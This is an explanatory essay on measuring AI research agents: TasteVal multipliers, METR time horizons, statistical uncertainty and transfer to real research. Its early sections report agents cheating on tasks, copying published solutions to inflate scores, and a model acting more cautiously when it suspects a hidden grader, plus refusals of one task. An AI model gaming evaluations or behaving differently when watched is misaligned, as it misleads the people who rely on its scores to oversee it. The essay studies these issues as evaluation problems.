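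The zeros are encouraging but leave some room for doubt. Opus 5.5 audited its own runs, and people did not check the submissions it had passed. If the true rate of cheating were 7 percent, even a perfect auditor would have a 5 percent chance of finding none in 42 independent runs. Jaffe and Sherburn partly credit careful prompts and task design for the result. Li and colleagues likewise found that agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly prohibited it, so the same models might cheat more on a carelessly written task.

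### How a flagged run changes the score

If the auditor flags a TasteVal run's official submission and a person confirms the violation, Jaffe and Sherburn replace it with the unflagged submission with the best validation score. If none remains, the run gets the weak starting solution's score. The choice of rule can matter a lot. Suppose an agent attempts the invented training task six times and scores 0.60 in each of five honest runs. In the sixth, it cheats to reach a loss of 3.68, which scores 1.05. Its best honest submission in that run has a loss of 3.82, which scores 0.70.

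| Rule for the sixth run | Average score |
|---|---|
| Keep the flagged score | 0.68 |
| Use the best clean submission | 0.62 |
| Drop the run | 0.60 |
| Score the run as zero | 0.50 |

The clean submission gives the best, though imperfect, estimate of what the agent can do without cheating. The agent may have used compute on cheating that it could have used for real work, or it may have learned something from the forbidden data that improved its later submissions. A score of zero is better when evaluators want to know how often they could trust the agent's result. Publishing the share of runs flagged and the scores under more than one rule would serve both purposes.

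### When the score misleads without a broken rule

Shao and colleagues use "protocol validity" to mean that an agent needs the intended ability to earn its score. The protocol includes the scorer and everything the agent can see, change or learn from. In their audit, they check whether the protocol exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the score is misleading as a result. Opening a file that contains the answers doesn't inflate an agent's score if the agent never uses them. A score can also be inflated without any strategy on the agent's part, as when the empty submission received full marks.

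Where they had a comparison, they measured the inflation as

$$G=S_{\text{exploit}}-S_{\text{intended}}$$

the score with the shortcut minus the score without it. In one test case that they built, an agent had to work out from data which variables caused which. The program that made the data always listed causes before their effects, and using this order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, so $G$ was 0.621. Across five cases, $G$ ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. These cases show how bad the damage can be, but they are too few and too selected to give a typical figure.

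The audit covered 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. It found misleading scores in 67 percent of the passing runs on Frontier Science, OpenAI's set of research problems, and in 24 of 36 runs on AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks. The rates on the other benchmarks were at most 22 percent, and the audit found no misleading scores in 139 runs on a short version of MLS-Bench. For five benchmarks, the researchers had examined only runs that already looked suspicious, so the percentages for those five don't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit may also undercount misleading scores. On the 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science runs, 94 percent of its flags were correct, but it found only 76 percent of the misleading scores.

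In most of the Frontier Science cases, agents found the paper behind a problem and transcribed its solution. Runs that closely matched the paper scored 0.850 on average, compared with 0.403 for the others. Other differences between the runs, such as how persistently the agent searched, may explain part of that gap. The scores are poor evidence that an agent can work out an answer nobody has published, though they might be fair evidence that it can help with literature searches, which is also a useful research skill.

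### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for signs of this suspicion in 16 runs each by Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, using Fable 5.1 for most of the reading. In about half of its runs, Fable 5.1 mentioned a "grader" or "verifier" other than the task's scoring program. It often tried to guess what this grader would allow, and chose the stricter interpretation of the rules. In one run, it gave up a modest gain because a grader might disqualify the submission.

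This caution makes Fable 5.1's clean record weaker evidence of how it would behave when it expected nobody to check. GPT-6 Astra never mentioned being in a test, but an agent can suspect it is being tested without writing that down. Evaluators could compare runs that differ only in how much the instructions resemble a test and see whether the rate of violations changes.

### Refusals

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data and averaged over the other seven. This could have made the two models look better than they were if the refused task was unusually hard, so they also scored every model and the human experts on the same seven tasks. Opus 5.5's compute multiplier fell only from 2.30 to 2.25, and Fable 5.1's from 1.72 to 1.68.

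Counting the refusal as a failure would have made a large difference to the measure of final performance, a geometric mean in which a failed task counts as 0.01. Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14 times the expert's score on seven tasks. With the eighth as a failure, it would have scored

$$\left(1.14^7\times 0.01\right)^{1/8}\approx 0.63$$

which is close to the 0.60 of the much weaker GPT-5.4. For a claim about ability, that would be badly misleading, because a refusal gives no information about how well the model would have done the work. For a company that needs the work done, a refusal is a failure whatever the reason, so evaluators should report how often each model refuses alongside its score. Treating refusals as missing also stops working when there are too many of them. Jaffe and Sherburn left out the earlier Fable 5.0 altogether because it refused so often on most of the tasks.

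## Comparing agents with people and counting the uncertainty

Even when the task is sound and the agent doesn't cheat, the score depends on which people the evaluators recruit for comparison. The agent that scored 0.75 on the invented training task would have scored 1, and appeared to match a human expert, if the expert's best loss had been 3.80.

### Making a human baseline

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for TasteVal's eight tasks. All had research experience directly related to their task, and they had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each expert was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review, knowing only a rough outline of the problem.

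The experts then worked with the same coding agent and the same 40 hours of GPU time as the models. They could also ask a helper model about the coding agent's progress, and the median expert did so 28 times. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The models were therefore compared with experts working without that help, who may do worse than they would in a job where they use AI every day.

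At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted as the baseline. If the quality of attempts follows a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. A model's multiplier averages over its six runs on each task, so a model that equals the baseline does about as well on a typical run as the best of two or three experts. That standard is fair for a claim about expert performance but too strict for one about the average researcher.

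An average expert's run cost $9,123, with salaries at $119 an hour, while a run of Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the price of one expert run, a company could run the model about 32 times and keep the best result, so a comparison at equal GPU time probably understates what the model can do for equal money. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than people at lower cost. METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people catch up with the model, therefore had no finite value within the observed range.

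### Two multipliers from the same runs

To calculate a compute multiplier, evaluators need a score that both the agent and the expert reached. Two runs rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker run, $s^*$. If $C(s)$ is the number of GPU hours a run needs to reach score $s$, then

$$M_{\text{compute}}=\frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s^*)}{C_{\text{agent}}(s^*)}$$

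For the stronger run, $C$ is the time it took to first reach $s^*$. For the weaker run, $C$ is the full 40-hour budget.

The performance multiplier ignores computing and compares final results. With $y$ for the final score and $y_{\text{weak}}$ for the score of a deliberately weak solution,

$$M_{\text{performance}}=\frac{y_{\text{agent}}-y_{\text{weak}}}{y_{\text{expert}}-y_{\text{weak}}}$$

In Jaffe and Sherburn's worked example, the expert finishes with a rescaled score of 1 after 40 GPU hours. The agent passes that score after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. Its compute multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2, and its performance multiplier is 1.5 / 1 = 1.5. On the invented task, a performance multiplier of 1.5 would mean a loss of 3.50.

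When an agent is weaker than the experts, its compute multiplier is the fraction of the budget the experts needed to match its final score. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts needed about 7 percent of the budget, or just under three GPU hours. METR used the same kind of ratio, with hours of human work in place of GPU hours, to compare people working with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6.

The compute multiplier works poorly for agents far from the expert's level. Every run that ends below the expert's first submission gets the same value, and a run that far exceeds the expert's best score gets no credit for the excess. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with one of three references (GPT-4, the experts or Opus 5.0) and convert the result into expert units. If Opus 5.0 were 1.5 times as efficient as the experts and a newer model 1.4 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, the newer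 model's multiplier in expert units would be 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1. The conversion adds uncertainty because the ratio between two references varies up to ninefold from task to task.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
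| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model here whose intervals lie entirely above 1. But Jaffe and Sherburn treated the experts' results as fixed when they calculated the intervals, even though the experts' performance varied widely. A different group of 24 experts might have set a noticeably higher or lower baseline, so the evidence that Opus 5.5 beats experts is somewhat weaker than its intervals suggest.

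### Why one measure doubles so much faster

For the leading models, the compute multiplier's doubling time since December 2025 is 3.0 months (95 percent interval 1.7 to 5.0), and the performance multiplier's is 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8). To see how much of this difference diminishing returns can explain, suppose that every doubling of GPU time adds 0.1 to a run's score and that the expert finishes with a score of 1.

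| Compute multiplier | Hours to match the expert's final score | Performance multiplier after 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.3 |

An eightfold gain in efficiency improves the final result by only 30 percent. The real figures follow a similar pattern. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose by a factor of 8.2 and the performance multiplier by a factor of 1.6.

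The two doubling times also cover different periods. Before the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months, about as slowly as the performance multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn found a clear break in the compute trend at that point and no significant break in the performance trend. Part of the acceleration may come from the shape of the experts' curve. A weak model's final score falls on the steep early part, where the experts gained a lot in little extra time. A strong model's score falls on the flat part, where a small improvement corresponds to many GPU hours. Steady progress in final scores can therefore look like accelerating progress in the compute multiplier. The saving is still real for a company that pays for the GPU hours, but it doesn't mean that models' final results are improving faster than before.

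Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the trend analysis under many assumptions, and the median doubling time of the compute multiplier stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. The evidence for a break in the trend was weakest when they left out the two newest models, but 82 percent of their resampled datasets still showed one.

### Why tasks matter more than runs

Suppose an agent attempts eight tasks and has a compute multiplier of 1 on seven of them and 100 on the eighth. The geometric mean is

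$$\left(1^7\times100\right)^{1/8}\approx1.8$$

The agent appears to be nearly twice as efficient as an expert, although it is no better on seven of the eight tasks. More runs would measure the result of 100 on the eighth task more precisely, but they could not show whether one task in eight or one in eighty produces such a result.

Jaffe and Sherburn estimate this uncertainty with a two-level bootstrap. A program draws eight tasks at random from the eight, with replacement, so some tasks can appear more than once and others not at all. For each task drawn, it draws six of the model's runs in the same way, then calculates one multiplier from the whole sample. It repeats this 1,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. In the example, about a third of the repetitions miss the unusual task and give a multiplier of 1. Others include it three times and give 5.6. The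 interval would run from 1 to 5.6 even if every run on a task gave the same result.

A formula shows how the number of tasks and runs affects the error. If the logarithm of the multiplier varies between tasks with standard deviation $\tau$ and between runs on one task with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $T$ tasks with $n$ runs each give a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma^2}{Tn}}$$

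Suppose $\tau$ is two doublings and $\sigma$ is one. Eight tasks with six runs each give a standard error of 0.72 doublings. Increasing to 12 runs per task lowers it only to 0.71, while using 16 tasks with three runs each lowers it to 0.52 with the original total of 48 runs.

Repeated runs on software tasks are also less informative than they seem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and 228 tasks. If runs were independent and had the success rates predicted by a standard statistical model, an AI model's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60 percent of cases. The actual figure was 83 percent.

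An unlucky choice of tasks tends to shift every model's results in the same direction. If eight unusually easy tasks doubled every model's multiplier, the models' ranking and the doubling time would stay the same. This is why Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in their trend than in any single model's multiplier.

### The time horizon

METR uses people differently. For its time horizon, human attempts measure the length of each task instead of setting a score to beat. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average. A task's length $t$ is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

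$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

The time horizon is $h$, the task length at which the formula gives a success probability of one half. The slope $\beta$ describes how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. For an agent with a time horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, the curve predicts success on 65 percent of one-hour tasks, 35 percent of four-hour tasks and 23 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, is about 24 minutes.

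When an agent's odds of failure rise only slowly with task length (a small slope), its time horizon is a poor predictor of which tasks it can do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excludes a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28.

The curve also has too few parameters to fit both of its ends well. METR (2026) explained that when a model gets better at hard tasks, the whole curve can become flatter, which shortens the model's 80 percent horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), a Bayesian reanalysis, estimated that METR's 80 percent horizons were off by about a factor of ten. The 50 percent horizon is safer, but it does not mark a human level of performance, since people fail too. People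 succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the two longer sets of tasks that Kwa and colleagues used.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining a model's time horizon as the task length at which its success curve crosses the human one. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50 percent horizon over the same period. The 1.9-month figure calls for caution because it depends on a crossing point, which can be as unstable as the one used for the expenditure horizon.

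### How long does a two-hour task take?

How long a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who maintained the code. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its time estimates probably exceed an expert's usual time, because the people METR hires know much less about the work than someone who does it every day.

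Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measurement of how long people took on 29 percent of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published in November 2026 by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), calculated how much such problems matter. METR treats each human time as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in these times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts all the horizons together, and the slope of the trend stays the same.

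Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and a third gives up after six. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.4 hours. If the third person would have needed at least six hours to finish, the geometric mean of all three times is at least 3.3 hours. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

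METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical professional. This bias could change the doubling time as well, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for it. If measured horizons grew from one hour to eight in a year, they would have doubled three times, or once every four months. But if the people who did the short tasks would have needed 16 hours for the eight-hour ones, the corrected horizons would have doubled four times, or once every three months.

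### Too few tasks where they count

During 2025, the leading models' time horizons were between one and four hours. The blogger shash42 (2025) pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that METR had only 14 tasks in that range. METR had also published the tasks' topics, mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, so a developer could raise its model's horizon, even unintentionally, by training on similar problems. A handful of tasks could greatly affect a model's estimated horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, solved about 60 percent of the tasks between one and two hours long but none of the six or so between two and four hours, and its estimated horizon was 59 minutes.

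A success rate of 50 percent on 14 independent tasks has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. With a logistic slope of 0.6, that error corresponds to nearly one doubling of the time horizon. Fitting the logistic curve reduces the error by also using results on shorter and longer tasks, but only if the curve has the right shape.

METR staff who replied to the post conceded that the number of tasks was a serious limitation, but disagreed that the logistic curve had produced the exponential trend. One of them fitted a differently shaped curve and still found exponential growth. Another commenter found a similar trend using a method that assumed no particular curve, though the intervals were wider. These results support the trend over several years much more strongly than they support any one model's horizon.

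METR (2026) responded by enlarging the task set in January 2026 from 170 to 228 and more than doubling the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Models soon became too capable for the new set as well. Ajeya Cotra of METR reported an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributed this uncertainty to the small number of very long tasks, whose human completion times are more often guesses, and to models having nearly saturated the benchmark.

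A saturated benchmark also makes small choices in the analysis more important. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those of earlier models changed less, so the correction affected the slope of the trend. METR still calculates time horizons, most recently in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues.

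Even a reliable estimate of past growth does not establish how fast growth will be in the future. Moss fitted four different trends to METR's data equally well, but the trends gave very different forecasts.

### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

Claims that progress is steady or accelerating require a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement. Temperature has such a scale, because one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on it. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps. If one pupil gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but not necessarily 50 percent better. IQ points have equal steps only by convention, because test designers fit the scores to a bell curve.

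Time horizons look more promising because they use a fixed unit, the hour, though researchers usually measure progress by doublings rather than by hours added. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. Counting each added hour as equal progress would imply that AI advanced more between those two releases than in its whole earlier history.

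Nguyen and Fithian tested whether equal ratios of human time correspond to equal steps in difficulty for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and fitted a flexible curve in which difficulty rises with human time. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model's horizon could grow tenfold from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than the next tenfold increase, to five hours, would require. Their method also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard curve on all 12 of their measures. The flat stretch mainly affects older models, but nobody knows whether there is another among tasks longer than METR's current ones.

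Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's original plot ($R^2$ = 0.996), so the plot may show relative ability well even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

This does not fully answer Lewis's objection, because the ability estimates also depend on an assumed logistic curve. Lewis makes this point about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a similar method. The assumed curve determines how much ability a rise from 50 to 60 percent represents compared with a rise from 80 to 90, and other curves can fit the same results equally well. Nguyen and Fithian give strong evidence that METR's steps are uneven, but they do not show that the steps on their own scale are even.

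The performance multiplier has the same weakness. Take the agent that reached a loss of 3.50 on the invented task, where the starting script had 4.10 and the expert 3.70. Its multiplier is 1.5. Researchers often report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, and on that scale the three results are 33.1, 60.3 and 40.4. The multiplier becomes

$$\frac{60.3-33.1}{60.3-40.4}\approx1.37$$

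although the agent has done exactly the same work. A compute multiplier based on a direct comparison with the expert would not change, because the agent passes the expert's result at the same moment on either scale.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose computing as their unit partly because forecasters can use it directly. They rejected an ability scale like Nguyen and Fithian's partly because new data would keep changing old scores. A compute multiplier of 2 means that the agent needs half as many GPU hours as the expert on the eight tasks. It measures research taste only because Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as efficiency with computing. GPU hours cannot show whether going from 1 to 2 takes as much improvement in judgment as going from 2 to 4.

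## How far results carry over to real research

Even an exact compute multiplier describes only the tasks in the test. Real research involves larger models, slower feedback, vaguer goals, other people, and problems that nobody has picked yet.

Each of these differences can lower the level of an agent's performance, slow the rate at which new models improve, or do both. Suppose agents' time horizons in real work are always $k$ times shorter than on a benchmark, and both double every $d$ months. Real work then lags behind the benchmark by

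$$d\,\log_2 k$$

months. With a tenfold gap and a doubling time of four months, the lag is about 13 months. But if the gap keeps widening, so does the lag, and the benchmark's trend becomes a poor guide to when agents could do the real work.

### Scale and feedback

An agent working on one GPU may find improvements that disappear in larger models. Suppose a change cuts the compute needed to train a small model by a factor of 1.2, and this factor shrinks by 10 percent with every tenfold increase in scale. After four such increases it is 1.2 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.79, so the change increases the compute needed. Testing only the small model would not distinguish this change from one whose factor also starts at 1.2 but grows by 10 percent each time, reaching 1.76.

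Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest efficiency gains in AI came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, as METR notes in its study of the NanoGPT speedrun. A benchmark that scores only small models cannot reward an agent for picking such innovations.

Scale also affects how researchers work. A large cluster can run many experiments at once, while TasteVal allows one at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn think agents' advantage is probably growing faster in parallel work. If so, the trend they report understates the rate of progress. The difference in scale could therefore bias their results in either direction.

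Hiding the score on four TasteVal tasks cut two models' compute multipliers by roughly half each. This suggests that removing this feedback lowers performance without clearly changing the rate of improvement across models, but the estimates were very imprecise. The agents could also still run quick experiments and build quick measures of their own, so the result is little evidence about research in which a single answer takes weeks to arrive.

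### Messiness

Real work also has features that clean tasks lack, which METR groups together as "messiness". Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 such features, with one point for each. A task scores a point if, for example:

- the agent can make a mistake that it cannot undo
- the environment changes while the agent works
- time, money or attempts are scarce
- the instructions do not explain how evaluators will score the work
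- the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer
- the agent has to coordinate with others in real time

None of the tasks they rated scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict, with success rates about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point of messiness. But success rates rose at similar speeds across successive models on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. On these tasks, messiness seems to affect how often agents succeed more than how quickly they improve. The finding may not hold for real research, because the messiest tasks scored just below the range for writing a research paper.

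TasteVal's tasks average 7.5 on this rubric, compared with about 3.7 for METR's first time-horizon suite. TasteVal is therefore about as messy as the messiest tasks that Kwa and colleagues rated. But Jaffe and Sherburn scored their own tasks, and the rubric weights every feature equally. Lacking a clean measure of progress and requiring coordination add only one point each, although Jaffe and Sherburn consider them among the most important features of frontier research. So a score of 7.5 out of 16 does not mean that a task is nearly half as hard to automate as a real project.

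### Coordination and the choice of problem

Of the gaps between these tasks and real research, coordination is the one we have the least direct evidence about. None of the TasteVal tasks requires real-time coordination, and experiments in which agents exchanged messages or results on Kaggle competitions produced conflicting findings. Those agents also shared a single goal and a score, whereas colleagues in a company compete for GPUs, change one another's code and disagree about priorities.

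Colleagues also know things that aren't in any instructions. This is probably one reason the outside contractors in METR's tests took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix METR's software. New employees lack this knowledge too, but they pick it up over some months in the job, while an agent that starts every task afresh continues to lack it unless its scaffold stores what it has learned.

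Most bounded tasks specify the problem, so they don't test whether agents can choose one. The nearest evidence comes from tasks that leave part of the goal open. On METR's open-ended research task, Mythos 5 focused on the wrong measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. The agents in the shadow evaluations had trouble even though the researchers had supplied the question. These results suggest that agents' judgment about goals is weaker than their engineering, but they come from too few cases to show how fast that judgment is improving.

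### Time horizons in other domains

METR's time-horizon tasks mostly involve software, so the trend might be specific to programming. To check this, METR (2025) estimated time horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks and added data on Tesla's self-driving software. The models in this comparison are old, so the differences between domains are now more useful than the horizons themselves.

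| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Estimated by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful value, because longer videos were hardly harder | Not estimated |

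Computer use is the clearest example of a domain where agents perform worse than in others but improve just as fast. With a fiftyfold difference and a doubling time of four months, the formula above gives a lag of 23 months, which is consistent with METR's finding that computer use was about two years behind. Part of the difference may have come from poor tools. OSWorld, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, attributed 75 percent of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

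Some measures of task size did not help predict success. On the freelance programming benchmark SWE-Lancer, a job's price was not significantly related to whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. An evaluator extrapolating from $500 jobs to $5,000 jobs would have had no reason to expect the model to fail.

METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. But nearly all the evidence came from benchmarks, which are easy to run and score, and so easy for companies to train on. METR expects real tasks to be harder, but did not know whether AI performance on them is lower by a constant factor or grows at a different rate. Self-driving was the only domain with data from outside a benchmark, and it improved the slowest. It is only one case, and far from research, so it can't establish a pattern, but it is a reason to doubt that fast progress on benchmarks guarantees equally fast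 progress in real use.

### METR's results of November 2026

METR's next large update included both checkable tasks and tasks that require judgment. Kinniment and colleagues reported on November 20, 2026 that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about one hour in March 2025. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

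Results were weaker on the judgment tasks, which included designing new AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the evaluation designs useful. But according to Newsroom America, the best recent models, such as Opus 5.5, were graded "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design seems to have needed more than a passing grade to count as useful.

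Models are getting better at designing evaluations, but nobody can say whether they are improving as fast as they are at software. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is not measured in units, so it cannot be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

If the gap exists because models are easiest to train on work that a program can check, it may last until companies find a better way to train judgment, and then close quickly.

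### Two discoveries tested outside their original task

Another way to test how far results carry over is to take a discovery from a bounded task and use it elsewhere. The best-known success is the Muon optimizer, which came out of the NanoGPT speedrun and was later used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Muon changes how training adjusts a matrix of parameters. An ordinary optimizer with momentum keeps a running average $M$ of the recent gradients, which indicate how to lower the loss, and moves the parameters in that direction. Usually a few directions dominate $M$. Muon writes the matrix as $M=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each direction, and drops the strengths:

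$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} - \eta\,UV^{\top}$$

Here $W$ is the parameter matrix and $\eta$ is the step size. Directions that have little weight in the average now get a full step. Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates their product with a few matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly.

Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's model, although it uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. Its developer, Moonshot AI, had to adapt the method by adding weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and rescaling the steps for matrices of different shapes. For Kimi K2 it also had to limit the attention scores, which determine how strongly one token influences another, because they could grow until training became unstable.

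Muon shows that a small public contest, in this case a speedrun, can produce an idea that matters at the frontier. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Muon is famous for having worked elsewhere and there are many other records (METR sorted 77). Muon is also not evidence about what agents find on the task, though it is evidence of what the task can yield, because people invented it.

The second case does involve agents. In 2026, Anthropic described an automated weak-to-strong researcher, a team of agents working on a problem in AI safety. The problem is how to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising an AI system more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

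$$\text{PGR}=\frac{s_{\text{method}}-s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}}-s_{\text{weak}}}$$

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak model gets 60 percent of answers right and the ceiling is 80 percent, a method that reaches 75 percent scores 0.75, because it closes 15 of the 20 percentage points between the weak model and the ceiling.

Two of Anthropic's researchers spent seven days on methods from earlier work and scored 0.23. Nine agents running Opus 4.6 then spent five more days and scored 0.97, nearly solving the problem on this bounded task. The agents worked about 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

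Anthropic then tried the agents' best method on new data, where it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The method lost about half of its benefit on programming, but its score was still twice what the human baseline had achieved on the original task. When Anthropic applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the method produced no statistically significant improvement.

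The agents may have exploited peculiarities of the small models and datasets they worked with, and being able to see their score encourages this. But a single failed attempt at production scale is weak evidence that the idea is useless, because Muon also needed changes before it worked in Kimi K2. Evaluators who want to count such a discovery as research should at least test it on new data and a larger model, and allow some time to adapt it.

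### Agents on real tasks at AI companies

Companies can also study how agents perform on work their own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the use of coding agents inside the company. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model.

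A 46 percent success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50 percent time horizon of a little under three hours, about a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's new tasks. If that ratio stayed constant and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon on real work at OpenAI would be about a year behind the horizon on METR's tasks.

That comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, and the hours may not be comparable either. An OpenAI researcher who knows the company's code finishes a task much faster than an outsider would, and the difference METR measured between contractors and maintainers is large enough to explain the whole gap. The agents may therefore be no worse at OpenAI's tasks than at METR's if task length is measured by an outsider's time. For a company considering replacing its own experienced staff, however, the relevant measure is the staff's time.

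*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a harsher comparison, in which METR-style estimates at an 80 percent success rate were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. These ratios probably exaggerate the disagreement, because Naam extrapolated the METR-style estimates from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR's 80 percent horizons are themselves unreliable, perhaps by a factor of ten.

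Naam's finding about growth challenges forecasts more. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, and employees may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. If the slower growth continues on a fixed mix of tasks, it will be evidence that horizons on real work differ from those on benchmarks in growth rate as well as level.

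### How much AI has accelerated Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic covers the company's overall progress. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing and benchmark scores, along with forecasts and interviews with staff. METR concluded that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research.

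Anthropic said it had redacted evidence that could help competitors. METR said much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The main public evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Including recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration on this index from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz acknowledges that, with only the public models, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

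This makes the assessment less independent of benchmarks than it appears. If companies have become better at training models for benchmark tasks, an index of benchmark scores could rise faster without useful ability accelerating as much. The redacted evidence may rule this out, but outsiders can't check. The public evidence also covers progress at the company, not the time each researcher saves.

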